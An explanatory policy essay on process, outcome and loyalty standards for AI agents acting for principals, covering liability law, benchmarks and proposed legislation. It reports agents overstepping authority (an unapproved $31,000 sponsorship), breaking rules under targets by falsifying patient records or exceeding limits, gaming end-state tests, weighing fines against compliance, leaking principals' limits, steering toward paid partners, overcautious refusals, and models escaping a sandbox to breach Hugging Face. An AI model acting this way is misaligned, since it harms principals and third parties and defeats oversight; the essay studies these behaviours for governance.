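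A defender of process standards could say that the process score was crude, because adding links to a justification is easy and doesn't make anyone a better forecaster. But the researchers based their measures on three years of data, which is more than most firms do before writing a policy. In every group, people who reported using the course's guidelines more were also more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worse overall. Perhaps good forecasters tend to have certain habits, but paying other people to copy those habits does not give them the skill.

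It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI agents. Those on outcome bias carry over easily, because the principals who judge agents are still people. The accountability experiments depend on how people respond to being watched, and software may not respond in the same way. Chang and colleagues, for instance, partly attribute the weakness of process accountability to self-consciousness. Still, the tournament shows that holding capable people to a plausible, well-researched procedure can work less well than simply telling them to get the answer right.

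### The Reasonable Agent Standard

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on who should pay when an agent causes harm, contains the most detailed proposal for judging AI agents by procedure. In one of its cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the goal but had never seen this way of reaching it.

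Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for the companies that develop such systems. It has four requirements:

- **Confirmation gates.** Before an action that is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get a clear yes.
- **Stated uncertainty.** When someone may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the agent must show its sources and how confident it is.
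- **Checks during the task.** The agent must periodically verify that it is still pursuing the user's goal, for example through permissions that expire or a limit on the number of actions.
- **Tamper-evident logs.** The company that controls the recording must preserve prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

Yao thinks courts could determine whether a confirmation gate existed more easily than whether the agent's output was reasonable. Judging an output takes expertise in machine learning that most judges and juries lack. A confirmation gate is part of the system's design, so a court can check for one in the code, the interface and the logs. If the logs are missing or incomplete, Yao would let the court hold this against the company that controlled them.

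The proposal also covers users who switch confirmations off, as customers of Robinhood's in-app agents can. An informed and specific choice to switch them off could shift some blame to the user, but it would not excuse a design that treats one broad permission as approval for any legally serious act.

A gate seems appropriate for the sale of 10,000 shares, because the total is about $500,000 and nobody can undo the trades. Sixty separate confirmations would defeat the purpose of delegating. A sensible gate would require the agent to show the principal the whole plan once, with a minimum price and a finishing time, and to ask again before departing from it.

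But the standard is easier for courts to apply partly because it requires less of the agent. It would probably have stopped the Davos sponsorship, where the agent exceeded its authority. It is of little use against an agent that stays within its authority and does the job poorly. An agent could present its plan, get approval, log everything and still sell in the worst hour of the day. To find fault with that, a court would have to decide whether the plan was any good, which again requires expertise. Rule 5310 lists factors for judging a broker's diligence, but no comparable list exists for an agent that chooses when to sell.

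Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposal against court decisions or users' behaviour. People may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading them, and the log would then record uninformed approvals as informed.

### Software as a trustee's agent

Trustees used to have to make most investment decisions themselves. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act lets them delegate if they take reasonable care in selecting the agent, setting the terms of the delegation and periodically reviewing what the agent does. In *O'Neill v. O'Neill*, an Ohio appeals court used these three requirements to test whether a delegation was proper. Palkowski argues that an AI system could probably qualify as the agent, because the Act does not define "agent" and the courts concentrate on the trustee's conduct. Lightbourne's earlier article, *Algorithms & Fiduciaries* (2017), similarly concluded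 that automated investment advisers could meet the legal duties of human ones.

On this view, a trustee who wanted an AI agent to sell shares would examine its track record, data sources and conflicts of interest, and then limit what it may trade and how much risk it may take. As part of the care the test requires, the trustee would later review the agent's results and any updates to the model. Palkowski warns that many AI systems are "black boxes", and that a trustee who can't see how a system works may find it harder to show that they chose it carefully.

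The Act's protection for trustees creates another difficulty. In *Estate of Cooper*, a Pennsylvania court said that trustees who meet the three requirements are not responsible for the agent's investment decisions. That is reasonable when the agent is an investment firm, because the firm owes its own duty of care and the beneficiary can sue it. Software cannot owe a duty or pay damages. If the trustee has delegated prudently and the vendor's contract excludes liability, the beneficiary could bear the whole loss even though everyone followed the procedure.

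### Logs, replays and tests

Process standards may work better for software than for people. A human broker who explains a trade a month later relies on memory and a few notes, and by then knows what happened to the price. An AI agent's log can record which prices the agent requested at 11 a.m. and what it did next. A reviewer can read the log up to that moment and judge the decision before learning the outcome, which removes the main cause of outcome bias. A full log also weakens the best reason for treating outcomes as evidence of how good a decision was, because the reviewer has most of the information that the agent had.

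If the developer has kept the same version of the model and its inputs, a reviewer can also rerun the 11 a.m. decision, which is impossible with a human broker. The reviewer could change one fact, such as the number of buyers, to see whether the agent responds to it. Many models choose their outputs partly at random, so one replay is weak evidence, but a thousand would show whether the agent usually sells in small lots or did so once by chance.

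Developers can also test a procedure before anyone relies on it. Chang and colleagues needed three years of tournaments to find out which habits went with accuracy, and few organisations could run tournaments for that long. A developer could quickly compare two selling policies on thousands of past trading days. The results would be imperfect because a large sale would have moved prices, and the historical prices do not reflect that. Such tests also judge procedures by their results, so a defender of process standards who relies on them accepts that outcomes matter in choosing a procedure. The process standard then applies to each sale.

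The main objection to judging agents by procedure is that people designed existing procedures around human weaknesses. A checklist reminds a tired broker to look at trading volume, and we assume that a broker who looks it up will take it into account. A model may request the figure because its instructions require it, then place the same order whatever the figure was. The log would look exactly like a careful agent's. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the difference, because it may not reflect what drove the decision.

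A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake, using a human checklist to mark down a model for skipping steps it did not need. The model might combine hundreds of small signals in a way that works well but matches no step in any manual. Yao argues that nobody can yet interpret a neural network's internal workings well enough for a trial, so courts should look at instructions, actions and approvals. This avoids part of the problem and is sensible for deciding whether an agent exceeded its authority, but it gives a court little help in deciding whether the agent exercised good judgment.

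Replays are a partial answer because they can show whether the volume figure affects the order. A procedure written for AI agents could require that kind of evidence and give less credit for steps that only appear in a log. It would also need a new comparison group. Trust law compares a trustee's conduct with what other trustees in a similar position would have done, but if most agents run on the same two or three models, they may all make the same mistake, and each would look as prudent as the rest.

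## The case for judging the result

Someone who tells an agent to sell 10,000 shares wants a good price, and cares about procedure mainly as a way of getting one. Supporters of outcome standards also argue that these standards give the operator (the firm or person that runs the agent) better incentives. The operator usually knows much more about the agent than a court or a customer does, and has a reason to use all of that knowledge if it must pay for the agent's failures. If a court only checks a list of precautions, the operator has no reason to take any others.

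### Negligence and strict liability

Economists have developed this argument most fully for accidents. Negligence is a process standard because people who cause harm pay for it only if they took less care than the law requires. Strict liability is an outcome standard because they pay however careful they were.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares the incentives that the two rules create, and his *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives a simple version of the comparison. An injurer spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm *h*, the total expected cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, the injurer bears this whole cost and so chooses the level of care that minimizes it. Under negligence, a court that knows this level can require it, and the injurer will comply because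 that is cheaper than paying for accidents, so both rules lead to the same level of care.

Strict liability and negligence lead to different results when courts can't observe some kinds of care, because they can't require that care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under strict liability, the firm might buy a safer one because it would have to pay for any accident. Under negligence, it might keep the old one, knowing it would be hard to prove that the crane clearly needed replacing.

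The rules also differ in how they affect how much people do a risky activity. Careful driving still causes some accidents, and under negligence a careful driver doesn't pay for them, so the driver has too little reason to drive less. Strict liability makes the driver pay for the harm from every extra trip.

### An operator with two precautions

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent sells blocks of 10,000 shares. Without precautions, it makes an error in 3% of sales, and each error costs the client $10,000. The operator can take two precautions, each of which lowers the error rate by one percentage point. The first is to make the agent get approval for its plan, which costs $20 a sale and is easy for a court to verify. The second is to pay engineers to search for unusual market conditions in which the agent fails. This costs $30 a sale, and a court can't distinguish a thorough search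 from a superficial one.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss from errors | Total cost | Operator pays under negligence | Operator pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Approval only | $20 | $200 | $220 | $20 | $220 |
| Search only | $30 | $200 | $230 | $230 | $230 |
| Both | $50 | $100 | $150 | $50 | $150 |

Under negligence, the court can require only the approval step. The operator takes that step, pays $20 and owes nothing for errors, so the total cost is $220 a sale. Under strict liability, the operator's cheapest choice is to take both precautions, which lowers the total to $150.

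Suppose using the agent for a sale produces a benefit of only $100, which the operator collects as its fee. The agent shouldn't make the sale, because it would cost $150 even with both precautions. A strictly liable operator would turn it down, but under negligence the operator would accept it and keep $80. Even if the court could observe and require both precautions, the operator would pay $50 and still accept the sale.

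A strictly liable operator pays only for harm that the agent causes, so it would not owe the client for a fall in price that followed the finance chief's resignation. It may be hard to separate the agent's errors from market movements, especially in a single sale. Strict liability also needs a defence for cases where the victim was careless. Otherwise a principal who gave reckless instructions could recover the whole loss and would have no reason to take care.

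Shavell's simplest model concerns strangers, such as a driver and a pedestrian, whereas a principal is often the operator's customer. If customers knew exactly how risky each operator's agent was, they would pay more for a safer one, and the law would not need to intervene. If they underestimate the risk, they use agents too much under a negligence rule. Strict liability corrects this because the operator must include expected losses in its price.

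Customers who connect their own agents, as at Robinhood, are both operator and principal. They already bear the losses, so making the operator strictly liable would change nothing. Searching thoroughly for failures is mostly the developer's job, so Shavell's argument suggests that the developer should pay.

### The legal dispute over AI

A claim for strict liability over a bad share sale would probably fail in an American court today. Courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care. They also require the activity to be uncommon. Shavell wants to abolish this requirement, which he finds in no other country, because common dangerous activities cause more accidents than rare ones. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current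 law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

Some scholars want to extend strict liability to AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should do this by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" in favour of applying it to all AI harms, on the grounds that it is hard to prove a neural network negligent or defective, but the article rejects such a blanket rule. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence for companies that develop and release large general-purpose models. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) calls the view that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules "technological exceptionalism".

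Much of this dispute is about how well courts can recognise careful development. In the example, negligence performs worse partly because the court can't assess the engineers' search. If developers had to keep good test records and courts could find experts to read them, courts could assess more precautions and that part of the gap would shrink, but the problem of excessive use would remain. Governments have not settled the matter either. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* reports that a Singapore government body published a discussion paper on agents in May 2026 without reaching firm conclusions.

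### Regulators that require results

Regulators can also set outcome standards before any harm occurs. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, analyses this approach in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017). A performance-based rule states a result and leaves firms free to choose how to achieve it. The US rule on child-resistant packaging, for example, requires that at least 80% of a panel of young children fail to open the package within ten minutes, even after a demonstration. Manufacturers can choose the cheapest package that works, and regulators don't have to rewrite the rule when someone invents a better design. This is a considerable advantage in regulating AI agents, whose methods change faster than most rules.

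But a firm can meet the required result without achieving the purpose behind it. In 1984, the economist Kip Viscusi found evidence that child-resistant caps had made some parents less careful, partly because people left bottles open when the caps were hard to use. Children could therefore still get at the medicine even if the caps passed the test.

The Consumer Duty, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority brought into force in July 2023, is a broader outcome rule. It requires financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers" in four areas: products and services, price and value, customers' understanding, and support. Firms must monitor the results that different groups of customers get. If a firm offering trading agents found that inexperienced customers were consistently losing money through them, it would have to respond even if every agent had followed its procedures.

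The duty does not guarantee each customer a good result, however. The FCA accepts that investments can lose money. It uses outcomes to find problems, but decides whether a firm is at fault by considering what a prudent firm could reasonably have done. Customers also can't sue a firm merely for breaching the duty.

Volkswagen is the standard example of cheating on a measured result. The company sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them afterwards. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US law allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring equipment on board, and US regulators accused the company in September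 2015.

Critics of outcome standards cite the Volkswagen emissions case because the company's cars passed the official tests for years. Supporters can reply that a process rule would have worked no better, since a car can contain all the required equipment and also have software that switches it off. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring emissions under real driving conditions. Trading agents should likewise be judged on actual customers' orders, preferably ones the operator did not choose.

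### Tests that score the end state

Developers already judge many agents by results. In tau-bench, a widely used test from the AI company Sierra, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. It receives a written policy, talks to a simulated customer, and uses tools to look up and change records. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the test then compares the final database with a target state. If the customer was entitled to a refund, the database should contain the correct refund. This makes scoring easy and consistent, and it allows the agent to reach the target in any way.

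An agent can also reach the target without doing anything useful. When a customer requests a refund that the policy forbids, the correct result is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. A later version, tau2-bench, scores both the database and what the agent tells the customer, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026).

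The score still does not measure how the agent got there. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 tau2-bench runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a perfect score. In 48 of them (83%), the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. The required steps included getting confirmation and checking an action afterwards. Sometimes the agent left the database correct despite skipping a required tool and risking a wrong calculation.

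A supporter of outcome standards might argue from this that some of the required steps are unnecessary. That may be true of some steps, but a missing confirmation matters when the agent has misunderstood the customer, and in a run with a perfect score the agent happened to understand correctly. Violations are also common in other models. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model, on the newer tau3-bench, though that count includes failed runs.

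End-state tests can be made more thorough. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business tasks scored by comparing the agent's final database with the ideal one, field by field. This exposes side effects such as duplicate tickets. Separate checks cover harms that leave no trace in the database, such as revealing confidential information. A share sale needs similar checks, because an account statement will not show that the agent told other traders how much it still had to sell.

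### Breaking rules to get results

The main objection to outcome standards is that an agent under pressure to produce a result may break rules to get it. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 40 simulated jobs, each with a numerical target and rules that conflicted with it. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. One model treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as "data entry errors", overwrote them and met the target.

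Li and colleagues gave 12 models two versions of each job. One version ordered the agent to achieve the result, and the other only made clear how much depended on it. Four AI models scored most of the runs for misconduct. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 broke them in 62.8% of its runs. Nine of the 12 models broke rules in at least a quarter of their runs. The model misbehaved under both versions in 109 pairs of runs, only when ordered to achieve the result in 50, and only under the softer wording in 30.

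When they later reviewed their own runs, seven of the 11 models that broke rules judged at least 82% of their rule-breaking runs unethical. Newer models did not reliably break fewer rules. When Li and colleagues compared nine of the models with their predecessors, the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. For OpenAI's GPT models, it rose from 6.3% to 21.2%.

These rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues designed every job to create a conflict. No person checked the AI judges' scores. The study also had no version without a target, so it can't show how much of the misconduct the pressure caused.

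*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) compared agents given a rising target return with a control group whose target stayed the same. Eight models managed a portfolio for 30 periods under a limit on how much they could put into one holding. The rising target increased every ten periods. No agent broke the limit in the first ten periods. In the next ten, after the target had risen beyond what a permitted trade could achieve, the average violation rate among agents with the rising target was 87.5%. The control group never broke the limit.

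In separate one-off tests, none of the eight models exceeded the limit when a user asked them to, but two exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when they had only a target return to meet. A developer who tested only whether an agent refuses improper requests would have missed this.

Other experiments suggest that pressure is only part of the problem. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. Where the rule appeared mattered more than the pressure. When it was in internal documents, telling the agents to see the task through and prompting them again whenever they stopped raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6%. When the user stated the same rule directly, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.5%.

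*The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly found that pressure to reach a goal raised the failure rate by 3.2 percentage points on average, while weakened constraints raised it by 22.8 points and an opportunity to do something unsafe raised it by 32.2. When constraints were weakened and the agent had an unsafe opportunity, pressure raised the failure rate from 49.3% to 60.7%. A principal who wants to judge by results can therefore reduce the danger by stating the rules clearly in the mandate and removing access the agent doesn't need.

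A serious case occurred outside these simulations in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation. Axios reported that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A standard based only on the models' scores would not have counted the harm to Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation.

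### Counting the breach as part of the result

Supporters of outcome standards reply that these agents did not get good results. A clinical trial with falsified patient records is a bad outcome, and so is a portfolio that exceeds its limit. On this view, the people who set the targets measured too little and should count the breach too.

One way to score agents is to fail any run that involves a policy violation. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a test of agents that organise knowledge, gives each run a score of 1 if the final answer passes and 0 if it doesn't, then multiplies that score by 0 if the agent committed any violation. An agent that gets the right answer by a forbidden route therefore scores 0. Only violations that took effect count, not attempts that the system blocked.

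Another way is to weigh the breach against the benefits of the result. This allows for differences in seriousness, but it may encourage an agent to break a rule when it judges that the benefits are greater. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose suppliers under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34% of the time. When they described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it again complied every time. Five of the 12 models complied just as often with the $2,400 fine as when no fine was mentioned.

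Shavell's work suggests that if only one breach in five is discovered, the operator should pay five times the harm for each discovered breach, so that its expected payment equals the harm. That may work for an operator that runs thousands of sales. For the agent's own instructions, a firm prohibition seems safer, at least with models that respond to a small fine as Gemini did. Li and colleagues also recommend training agents to treat rules as limits on the available strategies rather than as penalties to weigh against success.

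Either approach requires someone to detect the breach, and the final result often won't reveal it. Falsified patient records, for example, look like ordinary ones. A principal who counts breaches therefore needs a list of forbidden acts and a record of what the agent did, the same things a process standard is based on. The outcome standard still leaves the agent much more freedom, because the agent may use any method not on the list.

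Strict liability would also let a victim recover a loss without proving what anyone intended, which is an advantage in cases like the Hugging Face breach. Securities fraud usually requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks what could replace scienter if an agent commits a financial crime that no person intended.

### Operators who cannot pay

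Strict liability works only if the operator can pay. Suppose the operator in the earlier example has $1,500 that a court could take. Without precautions, it expects to lose 3% of $1,500, or $45 a sale. With the approval step alone, it would spend $20 and expect to lose $30, or $50 in total. Taking both precautions would cost it $65. It therefore takes neither, and the total cost rises to $300 a sale.

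Negligence works better in this case because the operator will spend $20 on the approval step to escape liability rather than risk $45. Shavell shows more generally that injurers with limited money cut back on care sooner under strict liability than under negligence. This is a serious problem for outcome standards because a small company or one person can run an agent that handles far more money than they own.

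The law could require operators to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this would exclude some small operators whose agents do more good than harm. It could also hold a richer party liable, such as a developer or broker with some control over the agent. Or it could make insurance compulsory. Operators with little money have a weak reason to buy it voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on their victims.

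Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can observe the operator's precautions and charge less for a safer agent. If it can't, full cover weakens the operator's incentive to be careful. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* addresses this problem by having insurers rely on promises that software can check, such as a promise that an agent will confirm an order is eligible before cancelling it. An insurer that wrote such a policy would judge the agent's procedure, even if the law made the operator liable for the result.

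## The case for a duty of loyalty and for combined standards

An AI agent can follow a careful-looking procedure, deliver an acceptable result and still favour someone other than its principal. Riedl and Desai's shopping agent, which paid $25 extra because of its company's deal with a seller, could pass tests of both procedure and result, since reviewers would find that it compared prices and bought the right item within budget. Some legal scholars think that such conflicts of interest are the main danger and that the law should address them directly through a duty of loyalty.

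An agent can breach this duty without being careless or causing a loss. Riedl and Desai say part of loyalty is that all the benefits of the agent's actions go to the principal. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades shares on information from a client, which is a breach even if the client suffers no harm. Likewise, if a developer secretly sold a hedge fund advance notice of the 10,000-share sale, the seller of the shares would have a complaint even if the price rose that day.

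### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote their brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI in August 2026. They want US law to treat the developers and deployers of consumer agents as fiduciaries, a legal term for people and firms that must put someone else's interests first. The duty would apply only when an agent acts for a user with delegated authority, and only within the delegated task. It would start in finance, health care and other sectors that already have such duties. Developers and deployers would have at least four obligations:

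- to disclose any commercial relationship, such as a referral fee, that could influence the agent's decisions
- to ensure that the agent does not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests
- to use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- to get the user's clear consent before certain high-stakes actions

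In the share sale, these rules would require the developer to disclose that a trading firm pays it for orders, and would stop the agent from favouring that firm at the seller's expense. They would also forbid the developer from selling information about the sale. The consent rule might require the seller to approve the agent's plan, much as Yao's confirmation gates would. Like those gates, the rules do not ensure that the agent sells well, so a duty of loyalty can only supplement a standard of care.

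Disclosure is on the list, but Genasci Smith and colleagues think it would fail on its own. It helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. A user may never see the options the agent rejected. Some users also let their agents accept websites' terms and conditions, so perhaps nobody reads the disclosure.

Their main example of the problem is Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which buys from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. Amazon has a reason to steer shoppers towards its advertising partners, and it does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. Neither fact shows that the agent actually steers anyone.

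The duty would fall on companies because a court can't enforce it against software. Ordinary agency law probably wouldn't impose the duty on companies, since an agency relationship requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to create the duty by statute. Their model is ERISA, the pension law, under which a firm is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions.

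They also think private lawsuits would be too weak to enforce it. Few shoppers would sue over a $25 overpayment even if they learned of it, but a million such overpayments would cost a developer's users $25 million. A class action could combine the claims, but someone would have to discover the steering first. They propose that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and that each agent carry a verifiable identifier linked to the company that controls it. So far, the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing.

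### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress would impose duties of this kind. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) said in a 2 June statement that he believes agents, especially in financial services, should owe the same duty of loyalty as other fiduciaries. His office released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June. According to the U.S. Senate's record of the bill, Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. No further action appears to have followed by early December.

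The bill, which is partly about competition, would require large online platforms to let customers use agents from other companies, and would require those companies to register with the FTC. Under the June draft, an agent may not manage a user's accounts in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user can see. The duty of care is a process standard, while the ban on harm concerns results, but only those that were reasonably foreseeable.

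The company that provides the agent must take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent complies. The FTC could act against the company over a pattern of violations, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. That partly solves the problem of small, hidden losses, because a $25 overcharge repeated across thousands of users could lead to a very large fine.

The bill would do less for someone who wants their money back. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation. The June draft also covers only agents that deal with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers. Robinhood has far fewer, so an agent that traded only there would fall outside the draft, even though Warner had singled out financial services.

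### Designing a loyal agent

Even under a legal duty of loyalty, developers must work out what a loyal agent would do. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposes a six-step procedure. The designer establishes the context in which the system will work, identifies its principals, assesses their interests and decides how to combine them if they conflict. The designer then checks that the system serves those interests, which is the loyalty step, and decides how much prudence the context requires, which is the care step.

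Identifying the principal in the share sale is easy, but assessing the seller's interests is hard because the order leaves out so much. A developer could study what other sellers chose, although Benthall and Shekman warn that people do not always act in their own best interests. They suggest supplementing this data with legal standards for what a reasonable person in that position would want. Combining interests matters if the agent sells the same shares for 200 customers in one afternoon, since the first to sell may get the best price. A fiduciary may treat customers differently, but not out of favouritism or self-interest.

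Benthall and Shekman also distinguish two models of loyalty. Under the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the principal's directions, and under the best-interests model it uses more discretion on the principal's behalf. Suppose the company's finance chief resigns at 2 p.m. and the agent expects the price to recover by the next morning. An obedient agent finishes the sale because it was told to sell within the day. An agent that follows the best-interests model might wait, and the seller could miss a house payment the agent didn't know about. If there is time, it is sensible for the agent to ask the seller.

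The economic argument for fiduciary duties is that no contract can cover every situation, so the law fills the gaps with the terms the parties would probably have agreed to. On this view, agents charge more to make up for the opportunities they give up by being loyal. A developer that gives up commissions may similarly have to charge users a higher fee.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal will work on AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises his argument that it is hard to determine what an AI agent knows or how much discretion it has, and that rewards, penalties and oversight designed for people may not work on it. Kolt proposes a strategy based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Visibility means being able to see clearly what agents do, and liability would be shared among the people and firms that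 design, operate and use them.

### Two attempts to test for loyalty

A duty is easier to enforce if someone can test whether an agent meets it. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tests an agent against a written contract that sets out its duties and a file that records what the user has authorised, such as spending limits and approved sellers. Seven automatic checks and an AI judge compare the agent's behaviour with these documents in 47 scenarios. Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned the work.

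Greenwood ran the test in April 2026 on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, after telling it what its duties were. The AI judge passed the model in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In some of the failures, the model was too cautious and refused requests that the user had authorised. A trading agent with this fault might ask permission for each of its sixty orders.

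The results give little evidence about conflicts of interest. Only three of the 47 scenarios tested whether payments from sellers influenced the agent, and the model passed all three. A developer that earned commissions would also have no reason to give its agent such clear instructions.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents a larger test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, with 1,764 scenarios in which an agent negotiates for a person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The agent is told the worst deal its principal will accept, which offers it may accept without asking, and some private facts. A program plays the other side and exploits any useful information the agent reveals.

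Liu scores the results and several kinds of breach separately, and combines some of them into a measure called faithful success, which requires the agent to reach an acceptable deal, or walk away if none is possible, without breaching its duties of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92% of the test scenarios, compared with between 6% and 75% for the 17 language models Liu tested.

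Models that closed more deals also tended to have more faithful successes, so the deal rate is a reasonable guide to which models are better. But closing a particular deal is poor evidence that the agent acted faithfully in it, because 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach. In 29% of the agreements with a breach, the principal still got better terms than the worst they would accept.

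Most models revealed the principal's limit more often than they violated it. In one case, an agent sought a credit from an internet provider for a customer who would accept no less than $145. The provider offered $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that the customer would complain to regulators if she got less than $145, and the provider settled at $145. Someone who saw only the first offer and the final deal would think the agent had gained her $5. When Liu added a sentence to the rule-based program's messages that revealed the limit, the program lost its entire gain above that limit.

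Liu calls a deal a breach of loyalty if it is worse than the principal's limit, a much narrower definition than the legal one. No agent in the test worked for a developer with a stake in the deal. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning off or at a low setting, and they did not include the strongest commercial models, so the tested models may have considerably higher failure rates than the best agents on sale.

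### Four ways to combine the standards

A loyal agent can still lose its principal money, and lawmakers have to decide who bears the loss. They could combine process and outcome standards in several ways.

A rule could give a safe harbour to an operator that follows a documented procedure. Benthall and Shekman describe a safe harbour as a well-understood minimum, above which the law treats a firm as compliant. For the share sale, the rule might protect an operator whose agent gets approval for its plan, sells at or above a minimum price and never accounts for more than a tenth of the trading in the shares.

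If the finance chief resigns during the sale, the seller bears the loss, as under an ordinary process standard. The two rules differ when the plan is poor, for example when the agent sells in half-hourly lots that other traders have learned to expect. A court could fault the operator for this under a reasonable-care standard, but not under the safe harbour. The safe harbour gives operators more certainty, especially small ones that a single lawsuit could ruin, but sellers can no longer challenge an approved method that has stopped working.

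Warner's June draft contains a milder version, in which certification by an independent body would create a presumption that the provider had met its duties. The FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence, so the protection falls short of an absolute safe harbour, as Biometric Update notes. Lawmakers could also withhold protection from any operator with an undisclosed interest in the trade, just as directors who stand to gain from a decision can't rely on the business judgment rule.

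A bad result could also shift the burden of proof. Normally the seller would have to prove that the operator was careless, using logs that the operator holds. Under this rule, if the price was more than 1% below the day's average, the operator might have to prove that it was careful. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues suggest shifting the burden when the defendant controls the evidence, and cite the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which uses presumptions in a similar way.

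Shifting the burden of proof to the operator helps sellers, who no longer need evidence they can't get, and an operator with good records can clear itself. But many careful operators would have to explain bad luck. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sales are careless, and 60% of the careless sales and 10% of the careful ones miss the 1% mark. Operators would have to defend 110 sales, only 12 of them careless, and would pass the cost of defending the other 98 on to customers. The seller would still bear the burden of proof for the remaining eight careless sales, because their prices were acceptable.

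A third approach is to require operators to compare results periodically and, if an alternative does better than their procedure, to switch or justify not doing so, as brokers must in a regular and rigorous review. Suppose an operator makes 100 sales in half-hourly lots and 100 at irregular times, and the half-hourly lots fetch four cents a share less on average, a gap too large to be chance. If the operator switches, future customers gain $400 on each sale of 10,000 shares, but the 100 who have already lost that amount get nothing unless another rule entitles them to compensation.

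Such comparisons could also expose disloyalty. A $25 overpayment is easy to miss in a single purchase, but a pattern of higher prices from a developer's commercial partners would be visible across 10,000 purchases. However, a person who runs their own agent for a few trades a year has too few results to compare. A developer or broker would have to pool results from many customers, and a developer that earns commissions might not want to look for disloyalty. An independent reviewer would therefore be better placed to compare the results.

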